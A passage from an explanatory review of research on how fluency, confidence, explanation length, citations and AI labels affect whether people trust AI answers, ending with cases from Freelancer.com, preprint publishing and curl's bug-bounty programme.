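K is the chance that the person retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that fluency leads them to answer "true", and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to base an answer on. Suppose K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.3. The chance of error then rises from 24 to 33.5 percent if fluency comes first, but only from 6 to 6.5 percent if knowledge comes first.

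*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compared refined versions of the two accounts. Both fitted the existing data about equally well, but two new experiments with 324 participants clearly favoured the knowledge-first account. Repetition still had an effect on implausible falsehoods, but a smaller one than on other statements. In the second experiment, seeing a relevant fact beforehand made people much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not shrink the effect of repetition. Knowledge therefore seems to help a lot without removing the effect of fluency, but people often consult an AI system because they lack the relevant knowledge.

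Reber and Unkelbach argue that judging truth by fluency is sensible as long as most of the statements people meet are true. They count it as sensible if it gives the right verdict more than half the time. The model in the earlier worked example got 70 of 100 answers right and wrote 98 of the 100 fluently. A reader who accepted only its fluent answers would judge about 69 of the 100 correctly, well over half, but a reader who accepted every answer would judge 70 correctly. Trusting fluent answers can therefore work well even when fluency carries no information, because the source is usually right.

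### Confident speakers

Listeners tend to assume that a confident speaker is more likely to be right (the *confidence heuristic*), but they can quickly abandon this assumption. In an experiment reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about something else that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

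Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much this depends on finding out about the errors. They asked people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either very confident (95 percent sure on average in the first experiment) or much less so (30 percent), and, independently, was either right about five photographs in a row or wrong about all five.

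The researchers measured persuasion by how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 166 has moved 80% of the way. The second experiment, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser had been.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident or unconfident adviser | Accurate or inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
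| Free after each photograph | 0.72 or 0.63 (could be chance) | 0.82 or 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 or 0.60 | 0.77 or 0.79 (could be chance) |
| Available for a price | 0.77 or 0.54 | No significant difference |

People followed accurate advisers when they had free feedback and confident advisers when they didn't. Even with free feedback, they moved their answers about halfway towards those of advisers who were wrong every time, perhaps because they believed the advisers had seen better photographs.

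The experiment in the last row most closely resembles reading an AI answer, which people can usually check if they spend the time. Participants could give up one lottery ticket for feedback on a photograph, and a perfect guess earned two. Among people with an unconfident adviser, 53 percent got feedback at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. Confidence therefore made people more likely to follow the advice and less likely to discover that it was wrong.

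### What readers infer from a model's explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. Its two main experiments involved 301 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

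The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

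| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

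In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. They were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model they read. Those who read GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 also trusted the models far too much, but those who read GPT-4o mini were almost as well calibrated as the model itself. The gap between people and models was therefore much less consistent in calibration than in discrimination. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging answers on it.

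In the second experiment, 179 other people read answers in which the researchers had varied the stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). Readers' confidence rose with each increase in stated confidence and in length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while answers without an explanation had about nine.

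The extra words did not help readers find the errors. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the confident and unconfident wording regardless of whether the answer was right. Readers were therefore relying on length when it gave no information about whether an answer was right. They might do worse with some models, since the open-weight models in *Composition, Not Conversation* were right less often in their longest answers, although those answers were about images.

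Explanations can discourage checking, much as confidence did in the photograph experiment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which an AI system answered factual questions with or without an explanation. People who got explanations thought the answers were better and asked fewer follow-up questions. They also relied more on the answers, including the wrong ones.

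### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond so strongly to wording, a model whose wording reflected its confidence should be easier to judge. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this effect using only the judgments from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65 percent or less, "sure" when it was above 75 percent, and "somewhat sure" in between. In these judgments, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models (last column of the table), though still not as good at telling them apart as the models were.

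This was a simulation, since no participant took part in a session where the wording was always honest. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more. The researchers also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which somewhat exaggerates the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5's readers was 0.649, still higher than the 0.589 with default explanations. A further experiment, in which 81 people read reworded versions of the default explanations from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, gave similar results.

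The instructions may have changed more than the model's tone. They asked it to explain why it was unsure, so it gave reasons for doubt as well as sounding doubtful. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it ended by endorsing a different answer. Readers had good reason to trust that explanation less, however it was worded.

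Better judgments of the model did not lead to better answers. In the exam experiments, participants also answered each question themselves, and 82 percent of the time they gave the model's answer. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Matched wording helped participants recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't know the right one, which an editor with the original report could look up.

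### How people read a hedge

Small differences in phrasing can have large effects. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, ran a simulated trivia task in which people could accept an AI system's answer or look the question up themselves. The answers opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
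| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each is based on only about 25 judgments, so small differences mean little. But people relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, about as much as on "I'm fairly sure it's". If this holds more generally, leaving out a hedge may be enough for people to trust a model, even if it doesn't claim to be sure.

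This design is closer than most to a biologist's choice experiment, because people could turn to another source. But it doesn't show that they were in a trap, because the researchers wrote the phrases and the wording was unconnected to the accuracy of a real model.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and let most of them see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to do better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

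Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. This is not strong evidence that the two kinds of hedge differ, because two similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. If they do differ, one possible reason is that "it's not clear" suggests that doctors don't know the answer, while "I'm not sure" suggests that someone else might.

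Hedges help only if the model uses them where it is likely to be wrong. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) offers a way to measure this from a model's wording rather than from numerical confidence. The researchers had a model write the same answer at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to refusing to reply. People then rated how confident the sentences sounded. Researchers can use such ratings to compare how confident a model's ordinary prose sounds with how often the model is right.

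### Rankings with length and formatting held constant

Longer and more heavily formatted answers also do better when people compare models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who help run the site, estimated in *Does Style Matter?* how much the resulting ranking depended on style. In simplified form, their model of a vote was

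chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s × d))

where a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in style between their answers, and s is how much that difference sways voters. Style here meant length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Once s has been estimated from the votes, the values of a and b give a ranking of the models as if their answers had all been in the same style.

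The ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger influence than formatting.

This adjustment is weaker evidence than an experiment. Some long answers win because they contain more of what the visitor wanted, and the adjustment removes that advantage along with the effect of length itself. Steyvers and colleagues avoided most of this problem by varying the explanation while keeping the answer the same. Votes also measure preference, and someone can prefer a long answer without believing it. Even so, developers who train on such votes will tend to reward length.

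### Doctors given faulty advice

Most participants in these experiments were lay people or students, who often had no way of recognising an error. Professionals might do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

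Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 85 percent on average, and those given faulty ones scored 73 percent. The faulty recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by more than 20 points on average. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

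Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 80 percent of the time and the most experienced about 82 percent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20 and 46 percent.

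Both trials show that professionals follow faulty advice, but neither varied how polished or confident the advice was, so they don't show which cue persuades people. The advice in the mammogram study was only a suggested category, with no prose. People can evidently over-rely on an AI system even without fluent writing, perhaps because they trust the system in general. Making answers less polished might therefore prevent only some of these mistakes.

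### From the laboratory to ordinary use

These experiments change one cue at a time, so they provide good evidence that wording and length affect judgment. Whether this misleads people in ordinary use depends on how often the answers they see are wrong, and experimenters usually make errors more common than they are in ordinary use. Irlenbusch (2026) similarly writes in *Human Trust in AI* that laboratory and online experiments are good at identifying causes, but that it is often less certain whether their results apply elsewhere.

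In Steyvers and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini answered 85 percent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly. For the experiment, the researchers chose 336 of these so that the model's confidence would be spread evenly from low to high. The model got only 63 percent of those right. Someone who expected it to be right 80 percent of the time would be 17 points too trusting in the experiment but 5 points too wary with the larger sample. Part of the over-reliance in such studies may therefore come from reasonable expectations that people bring to an unusually difficult set of questions.

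The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way. AUC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it does not fall just because wrong answers are more common, though it can change with the kind of question. In ordinary use, readers of GPT-4o mini might be right to trust it most of the time and still have little idea which answers to check.

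## Experiments on citations and source labels

Citations can influence people in two ways. They can make an answer look well supported, even to readers who never open them. Unlike fluent prose or a confident tone, they can also help readers who do open them find out whether the answer is right. Experiments on citations seem to contradict each other, partly because some measured the first effect and others the second.

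### References that don't work

Li and Aral (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *Human Trust in AI Search*, with 4,927 people who roughly matched US adults in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person read answers from Google's AI search, collected in January 2024, to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control leads to more or less crime. Google expanded this feature, now called AI Overviews, from 7 countries to 229 between 2024 and 2025 (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026, *The Rise of AI Search*).

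Li and Aral showed different groups the same text presented in different ways. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral combined the five ratings into a measure of trust. They also asked participants how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Change | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
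|---|---|---|---|
| References added | Plain AI answer | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One invalid reference | Only valid references | −0.021 (could be chance) | −0.008 (could be chance) |
| Passages highlighted by certainty | Plain AI answer | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Only uncertain passages highlighted | Certain and uncertain passages highlighted | −0.338 | −0.490 |
| Few users said to find AI answers helpful | Most users said to find them helpful | −0.213 | −0.286 |
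| Same text presented as an ordinary search result | Plain AI answer | +0.043 (could be chance) | +0.141 |

References raised trust by less than a tenth of a point. Replacing one reference with a dead or irrelevant link had no detectable effect on trust, and the result is precise enough to suggest that a bad link cancelled at most about half of the increase. People shown references spent about six seconds longer on each page. Even so, people whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer or later ones significantly less.

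Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer, so any others still worked. The text was the same whether or not the links worked, so people who trusted both versions equally were not accepting a worse answer. The experiment shows that people paid little attention to link quality, but it does not show that bad links led them to believe something false.

In practice, though, Google's answers to two queries were already faulty, so Li and Aral left those queries out of this comparison. One answer, about government policy to fight inflation, listed higher public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation.

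Li and Aral highlighted passages in green if they had valid references and in orange if there was conflicting evidence online. They concluded that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low certainty. But nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting. Some answers had both colours, and others had only orange, which lowered trust by 0.338 points more than both colours did. If about half of the answers had only orange, they could account for the whole average drop of 0.157 points, and using both colours would have had almost no effect. Readers may therefore have been reacting to the orange warnings rather than to highlighting in general.

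The figures for how many users found the answers helpful were random, yet they affected trust more than references did. This fits Schlicker and colleagues' suggestion that one person's assessment of a system becomes a cue for the next person, even when the assessment is worthless.

### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered each question in at most three sentences, and each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the person's group. Each citation was a number that showed its web address only when people held the mouse over it. For about half of the people with citations, the addresses were relevant results from a Google search. The rest got addresses picked at random from searches for other participants' questions.

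On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. People looked at a cited address in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. They tended to trust those 193 answers less, either because looking lowered their trust or because they had looked only when they already had doubts.

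After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations, while random citations raised it by only 0.126. This seems to conflict with Li and Aral's finding that invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones.

Differences in design might explain the conflict. Ding and colleagues made every citation random, whereas Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer, a change that is easier to miss. The questions also differed. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming sources raised trust for factual and technical questions but that people largely ignored sources for subjective ones. Five of Li and Aral's nine queries were policy debates, and references significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics. People may also find it easier to recognise an irrelevant source when they chose the question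 themselves.

However, both explanations require that people saw the random addresses, and in Ding and colleagues' experiment people looked at the citations in only about one answer in ten. For those few answers to lower the overall average by 0.268 points, trust in them would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. When people had looked at the random citations, trust in the answer averaged 7.55, only slightly below the average for answers without citations. People who had looked at a random citation also didn't trust later answers any less.

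Chance is a more likely explanation for the gap between valid and random citations. Ding and colleagues analysed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. But some people rate almost everything highly, and the 87 people who got random citations may have been harsher raters than the 110 who got valid ones. Li and Aral's main analysis had a similar weakness, so they also ran a test that avoids it. In that test, the small rise in trust for text presented as an ordinary search result was no longer significant (p = .27), and the uncertainty about it was roughly twice as large as in the main analysis. If the uncertainty in Ding and colleagues' results is also about twice as large as it seemed, the gap could be chance, but the advantage of valid citations over none would remain significant.

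The results of the two experiments are therefore probably consistent. Citations make people trust an answer slightly more, and most people never find out whether the citations are any good.

Other studies suggest that people value citations they don't open. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot to look things up and make plans. Participants found answers with citations more trustworthy but felt no need to check the citations. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time with every chatbot tested. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from chatbots whose references were less accurate.

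The layout of sources affects how often people open them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) found that people clicked least (0.32 times on average) when they could preview a source by hovering over it, and most (0.85 times) when they had to expand a list to see the sources. Perhaps the preview gave them enough information. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) found no significant effect of layout on trust or confidence.

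### Citations that help people check

Researchers also have to vary whether the answer is right to find out whether sources help people avoid mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources or both.

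| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but sources improved discrimination by leading people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When answers came with neither explanations nor sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With sources alone, people accepted 73 percent of right answers and 68 percent of wrong ones.

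The benefit was modest even though all the sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, which is often not true of the citations that models give. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but left them closed. Kim and colleagues did not assign people to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful already.

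When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources also raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some people had used the sources to find the right answer, but most had not, and the sources may have merely reassured them.

A relevant source can reveal a mistake to someone who reads it, but someone who only glances at the links can't tell whether they support the answer. This difference largely explains why Li and Aral's results look so different from those of Kim and colleagues. Li and Aral varied the quality of the links and measured trust, so their experiment mainly captured how citations affect people who don't read them. Kim and colleagues supplied good sources and measured whether people accepted wrong answers, so their experiment could also detect whether the sources helped people catch mistakes.

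Visible contradictions can reveal mistakes too. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident on three questions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. They were also a limited warning, since the other nine explanations were consistent.

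The best display depends on how accurate the system is. With Theta right half the time, people did best with sources alone, answering 53 percent of the questions correctly. If they accepted and rejected answers at the same rates when using a system that was right 90 percent of the time, they would get 69 percent right with sources alone and 74 percent with both sources and explanations. They would do better with both because they would reject fewer right answers. Accepting every answer would get them 90 percent right.

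Sources may be more useful when checking them takes little effort. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot for analysing how people move through a website. If a user holds the mouse over a figure in its answer, a panel shows the steps and results behind that figure. They tested these citations in two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, where every claim was correct, people rated claims with citations as more accurate than claims with no explanation. In the second, where some claims were wrong, people rated the wrong claims as less accurate when they came with citations than when they came with program code or no explanation.

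*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking information that an AI system had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages and a model's explanation. The explanations let people judge answers quickly but made them less likely to notice errors. Blanchard and colleagues write in their review that sources make checking easier, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

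### Text labelled as AI-generated

Readers can learn from an AI source label where a text came from, but not whether it is right. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted the same text slightly less when it was presented as an AI answer than as an ordinary search result. That difference could be chance. They were also less willing to share the AI answer, and this difference held up in the stricter test. The ordinary search result also had a different layout, so the label may not be the only cause.

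Other experiments have found clearer effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which learning that someone had used AI made people trust that person less, even if they already suspected it. In an older study, people preferred news articles labelled as human-written, although computer-written versions could score higher for credibility when readers did not know the source.

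These effects do not always appear. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that, in a representative sample of UK adults, the label made an article seem less accurate but had few wider effects. It also cites two earlier experiments in which labels had no significant effect on how credible or good people found the content.

How people react to a label can depend on what else they think they are reading. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Participants trusted profiles labelled as AI-written less, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. When only some items carry a credibility warning, people also find the unlabelled items more believable, even after researchers explain how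 they decided what to label. If AI labels work the same way, a website that labels only some of its AI text could make readers too trusting of the rest.

Readers who trust text less when it is labeled as AI-written are not necessarily making a mistake. In most of these experiments, the label carried no information because the text was the same with or without it. On a real website, labeled text might be wrong more often than unlabeled text, and readers would then be right to trust it less. Most of these experiments also measured opinions, not whether people rejected a good answer.

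In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, which one group was told came from an AI system and the other was told came from humans. Participants did not know that the guidance was right only half the time. On average, they agreed with it on 48.4 faces when it was attributed to AI and 46.9 when it was attributed to humans, a difference that could easily be chance. In this task, at least, the AI label did not make people reject advice.

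Under either label, people accepted about three-quarters of the right guidance and 43 percent of the wrong guidance. Pearson and colleagues concluded that people used the guidance strategically, because they followed it more often when it was right. But people could see the faces themselves, and participants in an earlier study had judged them correctly 67 percent of the time without guidance. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the guidance would agree with it on about 27 of the 40 faces where it was right and 13 of the 40 where it was wrong. The participants in Pearson and colleagues' study agreed on about 30 and 17. The guidance therefore swayed them on roughly four faces in 40 whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they could not tell when to follow it.

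People had good reason to rely often on their own judgment, because they were better at the task than the guidance was. Those who said they had not used the guidance got 70 percent of the faces right, compared with 62 percent for those who said they had always used it. People with warmer attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from computer-generated ones when the guidance supposedly came from AI. With human guidance there was no significant relationship, but Pearson and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the two groups differed.

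### Rejecting right answers

Rejecting advice is more clearly a mistake when the adviser is better than the person. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants got advice from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. They overrode it in 30.5 percent of cases, and the system had been right in about two-thirds of those. As a result, they made the right decision about 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they had always followed the advice.

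The experiment also tested adding explanations and showing separate advice for each kind of data the system used. With both additions, correct decisions rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent because people accepted more of the advice, most of which was right. They did not become better at telling good advice from bad.

These results show under-reliance but not its cause. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of which cues matter. People rejected 33 percent of Theta's right answers when they came with neither an explanation nor sources, compared with 20 percent when they came with both. Afterwards, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because an answer had no explanation, and 29 because it had no sources. One called the lack of links "a red flag". Rejecting a right answer for such a reason is close to the prairie-chickens' perceptual trap, although Theta was right only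 half the time, so people should not have trusted it in general.

Under-reliance does more harm as systems improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people rejected about 28 percent of the right advice and accepted about 61 percent of the wrong advice. At the same rates, people using a system that was right 95 percent of the time would reject about 26 right answers and accept 3 wrong ones for every 100 answers it gave.

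## What happened to institutions when a cue lost its value

Experiments like these measure how people respond to a cue on one occasion. We can see what happens when the cue itself changes by looking at institutions that judged people by their writing before language models were common and still do. Employers, scientific reviewers, software maintainers and courts have all left some record of the change. These records don't come from experiments, so other changes over the same years may explain part of what they show.

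### Tailored job applications

The best measurements come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The cue was how closely a proposal was tailored to the job. They had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post, and combined the grades into a score from 0 to 18. Proposals copied almost word for word from a worker's earlier application got no credit for tailoring.

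Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, applicants who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a more tailored one, so tailoring was a sign of effort. If hired, they were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The table compares this period with the end of the study. A standard deviation is a typical amount by which applications differ, and the dollar figures show how much less another applicant would have to charge to have the same chance of being hired.

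| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Extra five-star completions for one standard deviation more tailoring | About 5 percentage points | None detectable |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The time applicants spent on a proposal still predicted five-star ratings about as well as before. But employers can't see that time, and they could no longer infer it from how well a proposal was tailored. Among proposals written with an AI tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023, the ones that took longer were less tailored.

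Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three more points of tailoring raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30 to 40 percent. Employers soon began to adjust. The advantage started to shrink, then fell to about 10 percent after the website introduced its own tool. Few employers can have learned from their own hires that tailoring had lost value, since on average each posted fewer than two of the jobs in the study. They may have tried ChatGPT themselves, or noticed that far more proposals suddenly looked tailored.

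The adjustment was incomplete, because employers still favoured tailored proposals in 2024. If tailoring had really become worthless, some of them were paying more for a worker who was no better, which is close to an ecological trap. However, only hired workers were rated, and those hired despite a generic proposal probably had some other strength, which can hide a real benefit of tailoring. The earlier data had the same problem, but the benefit still showed up there.

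Employers instead relied more on a worker's reputation, meaning their record on the website. Reputation still predicted five-star ratings, but newcomers have no record. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could observe about applicants, including reputation and country, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal.

Researchers built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT, then removed the written proposals from it to see who loses when writing stops being informative. Employers in the model hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Abler workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little except price to go on. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Able workers bore most of the loss, since employers ended up slightly better off because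 the lower wages made up for the weaker workers.

These percentages are estimates from a model, not measurements of who got hired after 2022. The model assumes that proposals lost all their value, whereas real employers still gave them some weight. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and language models may have changed both the tasks employers outsource and how well freelancers do them. The model leaves out these changes by using only the earlier data, but the before-and-after figures in the table may partly reflect them.

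### Complex prose in scientific papers

Reviewers of scientific papers have also used the writing as a rough guide to the quality of the research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether it still works. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, often before peer review. To identify papers written with AI help, they compared the words in each abstract with those typical of human-written and AI-written abstracts. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a sign of quality.

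Among papers from 2023 onwards with no sign of AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published. Among AI-assisted papers, which were more complex on average, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published. The same reversal appeared in all three preprint collections and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. For an editor who can't tell which papers had AI help, the two relationships at least partly cancel out.

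Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak science, but their data also fit another reading. Publication depends on reviewers' judgment, so in lens-model terms it partly measures cue use rather than cue validity. Reviewers may have recognised and disliked AI prose, and marked papers down for it regardless of the quality of the science. And if the science really was weak, reviewers noticed and rejected it often enough that the language can't have disguised it very well.

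The comparison has other weaknesses. It looks at two groups of papers from the same period rather than following the same authors over time. The detection method also misses authors who heavily edit what the AI writes, so the papers it detects may come from less careful authors, and the most complex of those papers may be the ones edited least.

Even if reviewers catch the weak papers, they have more to read. After researchers began using AI, they posted 36 to 60 percent more papers than similar researchers who didn't use it, depending on the collection. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names, many of whom probably write English as a second language. Some of the complex writing that reviewers used to reward may have reflected fluency in English rather than good science, so reviewing could be fairer without this cue.

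The effect on an institution depends on what replaces the cue. Kusumegi and colleagues report no change in how journals work, but they suggest that AI "reviewer agents" could check methods and claims, and warn that editors may otherwise fall back on authors' reputations and universities. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly gave more weight to reputation.

### Polished bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices. In 2019 its maintainers began paying people who reported security flaws in it. According to Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, 73 of the first 477 reports, or about 15 percent, were genuine. The rest cost little time, because bad reports usually looked bad.

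Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, describes how this changed in several posts, including *The pressure* (2026). One morning in December 2023, he received a report of a serious memory error. It was in good English, gave plenty of detail and proposed a fix, and its author had a decent record on HackerOne, the website that handled the reports. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error. He then questioned the reporter, got invented answers that looked AI-generated, and closed the case that afternoon.

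By July 2025, only about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report took up three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours. At that rate, the team spent 10 to 80 hours for every genuine flaw when 15 percent of reports were genuine, and 30 to 240 hours when 5 percent were. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. The maintainers checked the reports and rejected the false ones, so they were not over-relying on polish. But they had lost a quick way to dismiss bad reports, so they spent more time checking them.

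AI was probably not the only cause. Stenberg identified only about 20 percent of the reports as AI-generated, although he suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters. Earlier reporters may also have found the easiest flaws. Ruby, Node and Rails, three other free software projects that pay for reports, saw no meaningful rise in the number they received.

The maintainers first tried to discourage bad reports. They asked reporters to declare any AI use, but according to LWN, a free software news site, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Stenberg also tried shaming people publicly, which helped a little. The project finally stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026.

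Report quality then recovered, but so many reports arrived that the team needed a rest. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would accept no security reports in July. By April, the share of genuine reports had returned to 15 or 16 percent, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them now involved AI. Polish still didn't help identify the genuine ones, but a polished report was about three times as likely to be genuine as a year earlier. As with the better model in the earlier worked example, reliability rose while the cue stayed useless.

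Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money, but better AI tools probably mattered more. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. His poll was informal, and people who hadn't noticed a change had less reason to reply.

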